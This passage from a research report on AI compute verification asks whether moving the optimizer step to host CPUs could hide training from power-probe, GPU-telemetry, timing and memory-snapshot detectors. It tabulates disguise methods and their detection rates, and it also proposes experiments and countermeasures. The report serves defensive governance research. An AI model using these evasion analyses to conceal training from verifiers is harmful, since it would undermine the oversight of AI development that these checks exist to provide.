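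Megatron-Core can split the optimizer step between the GPU and the host CPU. According to NVIDIA's *core.optimizer.cpu_offloading.hybrid_optimizer*, from the documentation for version 0.15.0, it updates half of the parameters on each by default. The instructions in NVIDIA's *Optimizer CPU offload package* set the CPU's fraction to 1, which puts the whole update on the CPU. NVIDIA still listed the feature in the documentation for version 0.18.0 in mid-2026.

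Even when the main setting stays the same, changes to related defaults can affect what a verifier would measure. In July 2026, DeepSpeed's documentation listed ordinary host memory as the default for offloaded data. By November, the default was pinned memory, which the operating system cannot move to disk. According to DeepSpeed, transfers need pinned memory to reach full speed and to overlap with the GPU's work. A routine software upgrade could therefore change the timing of the same training job.

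### Fine-tuning on a few GPUs

The optimizer step usually runs on the host because the model doesn't fit in GPU memory. Yang and Wen note that most high-end GPUs have between 24 and 96 GB. That is too little to train even the 8-billion-parameter model in the worked example, while a desktop computer can have 256 GB of ordinary memory. LoRA needs much less memory, but Yang and Wen cite evidence that it often gives worse results than training all the weights.

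The shortage is worse for mixture-of-experts models. One of the test machines in *OOM* (November 2026) has four RTX 4090s with 96 GB in total. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 35-billion-parameter model used in most of the tests needs about 560 GB, not counting activations. Training all of its weights on that machine would require keeping most of the data off the GPUs.

Ordinary users can find these features without specialist knowledge. The *Transformers documentation* from Hugging Face, which covers a popular library for running and fine-tuning open models, explains how to offload the optimizer state, the weights or both through DeepSpeed. SuperOffload also works with that library, and Lian and colleagues say that users don't have to change any model code. The online tutorial for ZeRO-Offload, the system by Ren and colleagues, includes a screenshot of the host's CPU and memory activity during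 the optimizer step. Anyone who can trust the host's own readings can therefore easily see the update from the host.

Researchers at large institutions also have reasons to offload. Maurya and colleagues point out that most high-performance computing centers have many users, who may prefer to train on a few GPUs now rather than wait in a queue for many. Some of these centers have hardware that suits host updates. Lian and colleagues list GH200 systems in seven countries, including Switzerland's Alps, with more than 2,000 nodes, and Britain's Isambard-AI, with more than 5,000 planned. They also list Amazon, Microsoft and Lambda as cloud providers that rent out GH200s.

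NVIDIA's *CPU Offloading*, a guide to its Megatron Bridge training library (version 0.6.0), recommends offloading when GPU memory is tight and slower training is acceptable. It advises against offloading when speed matters most or the model already fits, because running the full update on the host made steps 4.2 times as long in NVIDIA's test. Most of that time went to the CPU's version of Adam, not to the transfers. NVIDIA's shorter version of the guidance recommends optimizer offloading for mixture-of-experts models of 30 billion parameters or more whose layers have to be spread over several GPUs. The library doesn't allow its simpler form of activation offloading in such cases, so honest users with large models have a reason to run the update on the CPU.

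This documentation establishes that host updates are available and that developers maintain them, but not how many training jobs use them.

### Reinforcement learning on shared accelerators

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, which can take a large share of the time. Many systems alternate between inference and training on the same accelerators.

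The optimizer state is not used while the model generates answers, and it takes up accelerator memory that could be used to generate more answers at once. Several open-source reinforcement-learning systems therefore have a setting that moves the state to host memory during this stage. DeepSpeed's storage function can be used for the same purpose. In the documentation's example, the program moves the state to the host, does "something requiring a lot of device memory", and loads the state back. The function supports only the state of DeepSpeed's GPU version of Adam, so the next update runs on the GPU.

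In these systems, therefore, optimizer state in host memory is often only stored there, and the host does not run the update. Host updates are also possible, since Lian and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback among the kinds of training for which users with few GPUs need offloading.

An accelerator used this way would run long periods of inference, then a burst of training with large transfers before and after it. A verifier who sampled only a short period could correctly record inference at a site declared as a training facility.

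### Large pre-training runs

The clearest example of host updates in a large run comes from Huawei. In *PanGu-Σ*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe training a mixture-of-experts language model with 1.085 trillion parameters on 512 of Huawei's Ascend 910 accelerators for about 100 days. They estimated that keeping everything on the accelerators would have taken more than 32 TB of memory and more than 1,000 chips, so they moved all the optimizer state to the hosts, which had 750 GB of memory each. The accelerators sent 16-bit gradients to Huawei's Kunpeng 920 CPUs, which updated the weights.

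At first this was too slow, because the CPUs had to process a trillion parameters at every step. The team fixed this by updating only the experts used in that step. If a tenth of the experts are active, the CPUs do about a tenth of the work, and less data crosses the link. Together with other changes, this raised throughput 6.3-fold, to about 70,000 tokens per second. Because only the active experts are updated, a verifier could not estimate the traffic from an offloaded run by multiplying the model's total parameters by the bytes per parameter.

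Ren, Wang and colleagues trained the model on 329 billion tokens. Each token used roughly as many parameters as the 13-billion-parameter model they started from, so training took about 2.6 × 10²² operations by the usual formula. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for a run of that size. The run is almost 400 times smaller than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

An earlier run stored parameters in host memory, but that doesn't necessarily mean it updated them on the CPU. *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes training a 10-trillion-parameter model at Alibaba on 512 V100s in about 10 days. The team first trained a much smaller model whose layers all shared the same weights, then copied those weights into separate layers and continued training. To fit the full model, they kept selected parameters in host memory.

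Neither run shows what frontier developers do now. Both teams wanted to train very large models on about 500 chips. Frontier developers use tens of thousands, so each chip holds much less optimizer state.

At large scale, activations often take more memory than the optimizer state. In NVIDIA's memory breakdown for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, before any memory-saving techniques, activations take 131 GB per GPU and the optimizer state, including the full-precision weights, takes 32 GB. NVIDIA also notes that storing Adam's averages at 16-bit precision saves 10 to 12 GB without moving anything off the GPU. A developer with this memory profile would probably reduce activation memory first, and PyTorch's June 2026 work on frontier-style training offloads only activations.

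*MoFa* (2025), which models the performance of training on a thousand GPUs, reaches a different conclusion. It estimates that a CPU optimizer saves about 8 percent of memory and that its overhead falls from 9.6 percent to 0.4 percent as the batch grows. It therefore recommends host updates for large-batch runs on thousands or tens of thousands of GPUs. NVIDIA's warning about speed is consistent with this, because NVIDIA tested a much smaller setup, in which the update takes up more of each step.

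Optimizer updates on host CPUs are therefore plausible in frontier pre-training, but the published evidence doesn't show whether they happen, since a technical report can easily omit which processor ran the optimizer.

### False alarms and misread training

Finding an optimizer running on a host CPU would be weak evidence of concealment. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 training runs is concealed, that every concealed run offloads its optimizer to a host CPU, and that 1 in 20 honest runs does too. A verifier would then find about 50 honest offloaded runs for each concealed one. These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ratio without data on how often honest operators offload.

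Offloading the optimizer needs no explanation on a desktop computer with a 24 GB graphics card. It would be more surprising in a cluster with plenty of spare accelerator memory, though an operator there could cite *MoFa*'s recommendation. A host update would count against an operator at a facility declared to run only inference, because the update would make that declaration false whether it ran on the host or on an accelerator.

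A test that relies on detecting the optimizer update on the accelerator can also misclassify training that an operator has declared honestly. If PanGu-Σ had been tested this way, the verifier would have seen no optimizer step on the accelerators for about 100 days and might have recorded a pre-training run as inference. In an inspection that compares declarations with measurements, the operator's honest declaration would then look false. The same error could also lead a verifier to underestimate the total training at a site.

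Partial offloading is harder to handle than full offloading or none. With Megatron-Core's default split, the GPU updates half of the parameters, so the optimizer phase would look different from that of ordinary training. State offloading adds a large transfer before and after the update. A classifier built only from recordings of ordinary training might misclassify both.

Developers of such tests could reduce these errors by including host updates, split updates and state offloading in their recordings, and by repeating the recordings when a major framework changes its defaults. Declarations could also state which processor runs the update and what share of the parameters it handles. The verifier would still need a way to check these details, for example through attestation of the host's software.

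## Experiments that detect training from power and telemetry

Most of the evidence that a verifier can recognize training on a GPU comes from two experiments published in 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe to one chip's power cables. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read the built-in counters of nine GPU models. Both methods distinguished training from other work with more than 95 percent accuracy, but neither study lists an optimizer step on the host CPU among its tested cases. We can only infer from the signals they used whether the methods would still work in that case.

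### A current probe on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp fitted a coil around the auxiliary power cables of an NVIDIA H200. The coil senses the magnetic field of the current, so the reading does not pass through the operator's software. Each recording lasted five seconds, at about 10 million samples per second. They ran 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training with gradient accumulation. They recorded each model ten times in each of the four ways, which gave 680 recordings. Another 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle GPU, and brought the total to 930.

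The classifier was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. It first decided whether a recording was AI work and, if so, whether it was training or inference. Of the 30 features it used, 22 describe how the signal is spread over different frequencies, and eight describe its timing, such as how often a pattern repeats. None depends on the overall strength of the signal, so the classifier could not rely on training drawing more current. It correctly classified 97 percent of recordings from language models it had not seen, while always guessing "training" would have scored 55 percent. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate to 38,000 samples per second, accuracy fell only to about 95 percent, so a verifier could use a much slower instrument.

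The inference recordings covered only prefill, in which the model processes a whole prompt at once. Real use also includes decode, in which the model generates an answer one token at a time. Kimpson later rebuilt the classifier from the same recordings and tested it on both kinds of inference with a different model. It never classified decode as training. A version fitted only to ordinary recordings classified 2.4 percent of the prefill samples as training, but a version also fitted to disguised training misclassified all of them. Kimpson's equipment differed from the original, and the rebuilt classifier was only 91 percent accurate even on the original recordings, so the equipment may explain part of this failure. Still, a classifier that was 97 percent accurate in one laboratory could raise constant false alarms at a site that does a lot of prefill.

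### Why the update is quieter

A chip's power draw depends heavily on how many of its circuits switch each second. In the forward and backward passes, matrix multiplications use each number fetched from memory many times, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. Adam does only about 12 operations per parameter and moves 28 bytes to or from memory for each one. A GPU with 4,000 GB per second of memory bandwidth can therefore update about 140 billion parameters per second, which takes less than 2 TFLOPS. The same chip might sustain 400 TFLOPS during the passes. During the update, its memory runs at full speed while most of its arithmetic units are idle.

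Gargiulo and Kulp offer this as the expected explanation but did not test it separately. Their coil responds only to fluctuations above about 34 Hz, so it cannot measure a steady current. Strictly speaking, they found that the current fluctuates less during the update and that more of the fluctuation is at low frequencies.

The optimizer update in these experiments probably took less time than it would with standard Adam. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training the largest model would take 336 GB of memory, but every full fine-tuning step fit in the H200's 141 GB. At least the larger models must therefore have used a smaller optimizer state, which takes less time to read and write.

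### Disguised training and the rule for brief updates

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. The table gives the detection rates as 95 percent intervals across the 17 models, and the throughput losses relative to full fine-tuning for four of those models.

| Disguise | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected by a classifier that had seen the other three | Throughput lost |
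|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked updates | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

With a loss of 28 to 69 percent, an operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time for the same training. Running the update on host CPUs would probably slow training by a few percent to about 10 percent at large batch sizes, as estimated earlier. If this disguised the training, it would slow it far less than any disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tested.

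They added the rule in the last row because the update in diluted LoRA takes up only about 1 percent of a recording, too little to change features calculated over the full five seconds. The rule instead looks for one brief, deep dip. It calculates the strength of the signal every half millisecond, smooths the result over 20 milliseconds, and compares the lowest point with the typical level:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median level)

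The depth is close to zero when the signal is steady, and was typically about 0.68 in the diluted LoRA recordings. An idle GPU can also produce a deep dip, so the rule also requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to be below 10 kHz. The update meets this condition, while an idle GPU's signal is mostly high-frequency noise. Gargiulo and Kulp set the depth threshold just high enough to add no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they set it on some recordings and tested it on others, it added some false alarms.

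This rule depends on the GPU running the update more directly than anything else in the two studies. If a CPU runs the update while the GPU waits, the signal may still dip, but the second condition is meant to reject dips from an idle GPU. The main classifier might do better because its 30 features also reflect the forward and backward passes.

The rule could also fail on very large training runs, even without offloading. In the earlier example of a trillion parameters divided among 10,000 GPUs, each GPU's share of the update would take about 0.7 milliseconds. A dip that short would nearly vanish in a 20-millisecond average. The GPUs would still have to exchange gradients and new weights, and this exchange might leave a longer trace than the update.

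### Built-in counters on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings a second from NVIDIA's management software, which provides them on every recent GPU: how busy the processor and memory are, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Their 1,404 runs totalled about 117 GPU-hours and consisted of 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The hardware ranged from a laptop GPU to servers with eight B200s. Almost half of the training runs were disguised.

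They also used a random forest, with 166 features calculated mostly over 30-second windows. It classified 98.2 percent of windows correctly as training or not. That figure comes from a test in which the classifier had already seen other runs with the same disguises. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld one kind of disguise at a time, average detection was 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent counting disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier. (Gargiulo and Kulp cite 98.2 percent as the average for withheld disguises, which is too high.) The table gives the average detection rates for the 20 families of disguise, grouped by class:

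| Class of disguise | Detection when withheld |
|---|---|
| Manipulating utilization | 59–100% |
| Reducing memory use | 98% |
| Imitating other workloads | 99–100% |
| Presenting training as inference | 87–100% |
| Combinations | 98–100% |
| Spreading work over several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| Full-model training, with knowledge of the classifier | 87% |
| LoRA, with knowledge of the classifier | 43% |

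The multi-GPU result matters most for large training runs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute it partly to the classifier learning to recognize the traffic that GPUs exchange during training. None of the nine counters measures the direct links between GPUs, so the classifier must have detected that traffic indirectly, for example from pauses in power and utilization. GPUs exchange this traffic no matter where the update runs, which is a reason to expect that offloading alone would not defeat this classifier. But the tests covered at most eight GPUs in a single server.

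The false alarm rate was about 3 percent of windows. A GPU running inference all day produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so it would set off about 88 false alarms. A verifier would have to combine many windows before acting on an alarm. The results depend on the hardware preventing the operator from falsifying the counters.

### Which signals depend on an update on the chip

Without a direct test, the likely effect of offloading has to be worked out signal by signal:

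| Signal | Main source in ordinary training | Likely change with the update on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Brief quiet period in the current | Update on the GPU | Disappears, or becomes an idle wait |
| Extra energy per token | Backward pass | Almost none |
| Repetition at every step | Passes and communication | Persists, and may grow stronger if the GPU waits |
| GPU memory in use | Weights, gradients, optimizer state, activations | Falls |
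| Traffic between GPU and host | Loading of data | Rises sharply |
| Power used by the host | Loading and preparing data | Rises during each update |

Only the first signal comes from the update itself. Offloading the update weakens the evidence from GPU memory but leaves the energy and repetition signals largely unchanged. It also creates two new signals that a verifier could look for.

### The backward pass and its energy

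Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator cannot disguise the energy difference between training and inference, because training needs about three times as much energy for the same number of tokens. They conclude that an operator cannot remove this difference without giving up the weight update. But the factor of three comes entirely from the backward pass, which stays on the accelerator when the optimizer step is offloaded.

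In the worked example of an 8-billion-parameter model, the forward and backward passes for 100,000 tokens take 12 seconds, and a GPU with enough memory could run the update in about 0.06 seconds. Moving the update elsewhere would therefore save at most about half a percent of the GPU's energy, and probably less, because power falls during the update. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (Braga, Kemme and colleagues, 2026) timed each phase of training in smaller jobs, using six language models on four A100s. The forward pass took about 29 to 34 percent of the time, the backward pass 58 to 65 percent, and the update and synchronization between GPUs together 3 to 11 percent. Even if offloading removed all of the update and synchronization time, most of the GPU's work would still be the backward pass.

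Even without offloading, the energy argument is limited because it concerns energy per token, and a verifier who measures only power doesn't know how many tokens the GPU processed. A GPU running inference at full speed can look much like one that is training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training workloads on an H100, and about 35 percent had an arithmetic intensity (operations per byte of memory traffic) within the training range. To use the factor of three, a verifier would need a trustworthy count of the tokens the operator served. Without one, the classifier has to rely on patterns over time.

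A backward pass also doesn't prove that anyone updated a model, which matters under a treaty such as MIRI's draft. If the update runs on the accelerator, the accelerator's activity can help distinguish training from research that discards its gradients. If the update runs on the host, the GPU does the same arithmetic in both cases, and only its traffic with the host or evidence from the host itself could distinguish them.

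One of Kimpson's runs comes close to testing whether the backward pass alone is enough to reveal training. The GPU trained a small model but discarded every update, and Kimpson's detector flagged every window of the run as unlike the declared inference. This result is consistent with the backward pass being enough but does not prove it, because the GPU may have computed each update before discarding it, which would still have affected the current.

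### The rhythm of training steps

When many GPUs train a model together, they draw high power while computing and less while exchanging gradients, and this cycle repeats with every step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks this cycle in the power draw of an entire facility, even when the length of the steps drifts. It does not look for the optimizer's update. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without such a run. The meter had to take at least two readings per second.

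Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, none of which involved the host. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid a large share of recordings. In small-scale tests, this variation raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent.

A host update would probably preserve the rhythm in power draw. If the GPUs wait for the CPUs, each step gains a second period of lower power. The size of the drop is uncertain. Braga and colleagues note that a GPU with nothing to run may draw only tens of watts, while one stuck partway through a program draws nearly as much as a working one. According to *AI Load Dynamics* (2025), a GPU between batches often draws 60 to 70 percent of its peak power, because it keeps its clock speed high for the next batch. The drop during the wait would therefore probably be visible, but much smaller than if the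 GPUs were fully idle.

Software that overlaps the update with the GPU's work, such as SuperOffload, removes most of this wait. But communication between GPUs would still interrupt the computation, and in the simulations those interruptions create the rhythm.

The detector has other weaknesses. Kimpson and colleagues did not test it on a real facility, and on a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, the rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts. The detector searches for steps lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, so it would miss the 12-second step in the worked example unless the verifier extended its range. Some inference is also regular, so a server that processes large batches of prompts one after another could set off the detector without doing any training.

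### Traffic and memory during a host update

Maurya, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Memory Wall*, recorded how a GPU behaves during an offloaded training step. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on an H100 with DeepSpeed, running all of Adam on the CPU. Each step had two forward and backward passes before the update.

During the forward passes, the GPU and host exchanged almost no data. During the backward passes, gradients moved in both directions because DeepSpeed accumulated them in host memory. During the update, data moved only from the host to the GPU, as the new weights returned. GPU memory use followed the same cycle: it started at about 25 GB, rose by about 27 GB as the forward pass stored its activations, and fell back to roughly the size of the weights while the CPU ran the update.

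This pattern differs greatly from ordinary inference, in which the weights stay on the GPU and the host sends and receives mostly text. In the Maurya et al. experiment, even software that moved as little data as possible would have had to send 26 GB of gradients out and 26 GB of weights back for every update. Of Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters, the two for PCIe traffic and the one for memory in use could in principle record this pattern.

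Their classifier might not recognize the pattern as training, since it can only learn from the examples it has seen. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings include a workload, labelled as non-AI, that copies data from the host to the GPU. A classifier trained on them might therefore treat the return of new weights as evidence against training. It could also confuse offloaded training with inference that keeps part of a large model in host memory, which also causes heavy traffic between the host and the GPU.

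One reading per second may also be too slow, since each transfer in the worked example takes only half a second over PCIe. On a GH200, the transfer would be even faster and would not use PCIe. None of the nine GPU models in the study was a superchip like the GH200, so it is unclear whether the PCIe counters would register this traffic. A counter that totaled the bytes sent over either kind of link would be more reliable than occasional readings of speed.

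### Power at the plug

Rahman and Tajdari also connected a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 to a smart plug that measured its total power once a second. They ran 49 workloads and collected 13,571 pairs of readings from the plug and the GPU. For ordinary workloads, each additional watt reported by the GPU corresponded to 0.97 watts at the plug, so the GPU's own readings were accurate. A large mismatch could therefore alert a verifier to falsified readings.

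The gap between the two readings is the power used by the rest of the computer. It was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific workloads, but 180 to 230 watts for four families of disguise that used the CPU heavily. The GPU's counters registered none of this extra activity, but a cheap meter at the wall did.

This is the closest either study comes to detecting an offloaded optimizer, which would also put a heavy load on the CPU. However, Rahman and Tajdari attribute the extra load to disguising the GPU's activity. Offloading would also have a smaller effect on a server with large batches, where the CPU runs the update for only a small part of each step. On JUPITER, offloading added at most about 3 percent to a superchip's average power. That increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation with a meter for a whole rack. A meter on the CPU's own supply would be more likely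 to detect it, particularly if it recorded fast enough to show bursts once per training step.

Heavy CPU use also has innocent causes, such as data preparation. Braga and colleagues found that a medical imaging model spent about 32 percent of its training time waiting for the CPU to prepare images. Language models need much less data preparation, so a busy CPU would be more suspicious at a site that claimed to serve only text. Timing could also help distinguish a host update from data preparation, because a host update follows a backward pass and comes with large transfers in both directions, whereas prepared data moves only towards the GPU.

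### Tests that use timing and memory

If the operator controls both the GPU and its host, the verifier cannot trust any of the counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026) looked for signals that would remain useful in this situation. In the study, the verifier sends the GPU a task and times the answer, which takes longer if the GPU is secretly busy with something else.

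Three of the four tests by Monfared and colleagues measure this kind of competition for the chip's processors. One test searches for a number that satisfies a mathematical condition, another runs a long chain of calculations that cannot be done in parallel, and the third multiplies large matrices. They ran the tests alongside language models on T4 and H100 GPUs, and larger models generally delayed the answers more. The matrix test is the most relevant to training because it competes for the same circuits as the forward and backward passes. Offloading the optimizer step would hardly reduce that competition. But the experiments used only inference as the competing workload, and because inference uses these circuits too, a slow answer shows that the GPU is busy but not whether it is training.

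The fourth test checks whether data is still in the GPU's memory. The verifier fills a large part of the memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that needs it. If the operator has moved the data to the host to make room for something else, the answer arrives late. With 60 GB of data on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds. Running a 72-billion-parameter language model caused a clear delay because the model was too large to share the GPU's memory with the data.

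Offloading would weaken this memory test. With 60 of the H100's 80 GB occupied, the remaining 20 GB could hold the weights, gradients and optimizer state for ordinary training of a model with only about 1.25 billion parameters. If the gradients and optimizer state were on the host, the same space could hold the weights of a model with up to 10 billion parameters, before counting activations. Inference on that model would need the same space for weights, so the test would be much less able to block training while permitting inference.

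Monfared and colleagues present these signals as rough indicators and do not set thresholds or report error rates. The three processor tests slow down legitimate work and use more power. The memory test slows work only a little, but it takes up memory that an honest operator would want to use.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would run the same model on the same data with the update in different places, while recording the GPU's current, its counters, the traffic to the host, the CPU's power and the power at the wall. At a minimum, it would include these workloads:

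| Workload | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Prefill, decode, and inference with heavy host traffic | Measure false alarms |
| Forward and backward passes with no optimizer | Isolate the trace of the backward pass |
| Training with the update on the GPU | Provide a baseline |
| Training with the update on the CPU while the GPU waits | Test the simplest form of offloading |
| Training with the CPU update overlapped with GPU work | Test offloading with little waiting |
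| Update split between CPU and GPU | Test partial offloading |
| Optimizer state stored on the host but updated on the GPU | Check for confusion with host updates |

The number of tokens per step matters as much as the choice of workloads. Most of Gargiulo and Kulp's fine-tuning runs used eight sequences of 512 tokens, or 4,096 tokens per step. In the worked example, offloading over PCIe at about that size makes a step four times as long, so the GPU would wait about three quarters of the time. A classifier could easily learn to recognize such long waits, but it might then fail on larger batches, where waiting takes a few percent of the step or less. The experiment should therefore include batches from a few thousand tokens per step to at least a million.

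Recordings would also have to be longer. Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's study contained at least one complete update. In the worked example, a step takes 12 seconds, so a five-second recording would usually contain no complete update, even with the update on the GPU. Experimenters should record several steps at a time and report separate detection rates for windows with and without an update.

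The researchers should first apply the two existing classifiers without retraining them, to test current methods. They could then fit new classifiers with and without examples of host updates, and test them on models and machines not used in the fitting. They should report every detection rate at the same false alarm rate, along with the throughput lost to offloading, so readers can compare that loss with the 28 to 69 percent for other disguises. The experiments could start on a single GPU, but would need repeating on a server with eight GPUs, on a superchip, and on a cluster of several servers, where communication between GPUs may be the strongest signal.

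The first stage would not be expensive. Gargiulo and Kulp used an H200 with a probe already attached, hosted by the company Amodo Design. They made 170 five-second recordings of each disguise, or about 14 minutes of data, and have published all their recordings. Rahman and Tajdari have published the code for their workloads.

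## Verification designs that do not need to see the update

Wherever the optimizer runs, the new weights must return to the accelerators for the model to improve. They must be in place before the next step, or one step later with ZeRO-Offload's delayed update. During inference, the weights stay fixed until the operator installs another model. A verifier can therefore look for changes in the weights and ignore how they were calculated. With a step about every 13 seconds, as in the worked example over PCIe, training changes the weights about 6,400 times a day, while a company that released a new model every hour would change them 24 times.

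### Matching the weights to a declared model

In the simplest design that uses this difference, the operator registers its model and the verifier then tests whether the accelerators are running it. To register a model, the operator gives the verifier a hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes but does not reveal the weights.

The verifier then reruns a sample of the operator's work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes two ways to compare the results. The verifier can compare intermediate values inside the network, or the operator can share the random seed used to choose each token, so that the rerun should produce the same output. One method of the second kind could distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly within 300 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*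 (2026) avoids a full rerun. In the basic form of its test, the verifier picks a random value from the operator's record of the computation and checks whether the declared weights would have produced it from its inputs. A record from a different model should fail many of these checks.

Honest reruns don't always match either, because accelerators add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and the batch, and each order rounds differently. Statistical methods such as *DiFR* (2025) allow for this noise. But one training update changes the weights very little, so a tolerant test might miss the first steps of a run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes the need for tolerance by reproducing the rounding. It predicted the exact outputs of a language model on four types of NVIDIA accelerator, given the hardware setup, software versions, weights,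 batch size, and how the model is split among chips. Of these, only the batch size changes while a model is serving users, and the operator can log it. Exact matching should expose even slight training of the model that gives the answers.

Ordinary serving methods would cause some false alarms. *DiFR* did not test speculative decoding, in which the system uses little compute to draft several tokens and the main model then checks them. Each variety of speculative decoding would need a slightly different test.

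An operator can register a new hash for every legitimate model update, even if updates are hourly. A model that learns continuously from its users would need new hashes constantly, but such a model is in training, so the operator could not honestly declare the facility as inference only.

The main weakness of these tests is that they cover only the answers the operator reports. An operator could serve the declared model honestly and train a second copy on spare capacity, as in one of Kimpson's experiments. The second copy need not serve any queries, so the verifier would have no outputs to check. Catching it requires evidence about everything the accelerators store or compute.

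### Snapshots of accelerator memory

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed getting this evidence from the accelerator's memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy the weights to the operator's storage, and keep a hash of the copy. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and require the operator to provide the weights matching each hash. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each copy.

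The number of chips to inspect depends on the share of the operator's chips that took part in the run (r), the snapshots per chip per day (f) and the length of the inspection period in days (T). If the run lasts as long as the inspection period, the number needed to catch it with probability p is:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q), where q = r × (1 − e^(−fT))

For example, a run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy about 3,800 H100s for 30 days at full speed. If the operator owns 100,000 chips, r is 3.8 percent. With one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, about 95 percent of the participating chips would hold at least one snapshot from the run. Inspecting about 63 chips a month would then give a 90 percent chance of finding a chip that holds one.

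Offloading does not prevent this, because the forward and backward passes need the current weights in accelerator memory. Systems like ZeRO-Offload keep a full low-precision copy there. MegaTrain fetches one layer at a time, so a snapshot would capture only a fragment of the model. But if that fragment matched no registered model, it would still contradict a site's declaration that it runs only inference.

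If the operator declares training, the verifier has to check the operator's account of how the weights were produced. The operator supplies the data, settings and periodic checkpoints, and the verifier reruns a few randomly chosen segments between checkpoints. As Shavit notes, checkpoints must include the optimizer state when the optimizer is Adam. With offloading, that state is in host memory, so an accelerator snapshot would not capture it. The operator must therefore save and supply it, which in the 8-billion-parameter example takes 96 GB per checkpoint.

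*SciCheck* (2026) shows how such a rerun can handle nondeterminism. The operator commits to its checkpoints before learning which segments the verifier will pick. The verifier reruns each chosen segment from its starting weights and optimizer state, then calculates:

error = distance between rerun and claimed weights ÷ distance between rerun and starting weights

An error of 0.01 means that the two results differ by 1 percent of the distance the weights moved. The verifier sets the error limit by rerunning segments of its own honest training and adding a margin. *OVIG* (2026) explains that an exact match is hard to require in training because rounding varies with the accelerator and with how operations are scheduled and combined, and software that enforces one result can raise costs. Adam may also round differently on a CPU and a GPU, so an operator might need to declare which processor ran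 each update.

Recomputation is also open to forgery. Shavit acknowledges that researchers have fooled early versions of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which supposed training code contains no real update and instead overwrites the weights with values prepared in advance. Its countermeasures include inspecting the code, requiring a random order for the training data, and testing whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it most recently processed. A random order is impossible in reinforcement learning when the model generates its own training data during training.

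To protect the operator's secrets, Shavit would run the checks on a small cluster that both parties trust, with no outside connection. The verifier would otherwise receive only hashes. Storage, pauses for snapshots and reruns all add overhead, and Shavit expects operators to accept 1 percent much more readily than 20 percent.

A harder problem is that AI accelerators also run other programs, such as climate models. Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish these programs from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from snapshots. The guarantee would therefore cover only the chips that an operator agreed to have monitored.

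### Attesting the code on the accelerator

A verifier could instead ask what code the accelerators ran. Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, signed records of the code and data behind each result. The operator would declare whether a job was training or inference and where its weights and data were in memory. Trusted system software would check the declaration or sign a log for the verifier to check later.

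Code for a backward pass would contradict a declaration of pure inference, but under MIRI's draft treaty only the code that uses the gradients would establish a training run. When the optimizer step is offloaded, that code runs on the host.

Even the backward pass may be hard to recognize, because it consists largely of matrix multiplications, as the forward pass does, and the same routine can serve both. A list of approved routines would therefore reveal little without their input data and the order in which the accelerator ran them. Baker and colleagues list verifying code that an operator has deliberately obscured as an open technical problem.

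All of this also depends on the security of the chips. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind. A hardware flaw usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues suggest relying first on methods that are easier to deploy while manufacturers develop more secure chips.

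### Network taps, re-execution and memory checks

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI, 2026) proposes a design that requires no trust in the operator's chips. It would divide a data center into closed groups of machines called pods, each with a few hundred accelerators, and put a tap on every link that carries requests in or answers out. The tap sends the verifier only hashes of the traffic, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching traffic inside a sealed evaluation room in its own facility, where computers rerun the declared work. In principle, the pod's inputs and the declared computation should account for everything that left the pod.

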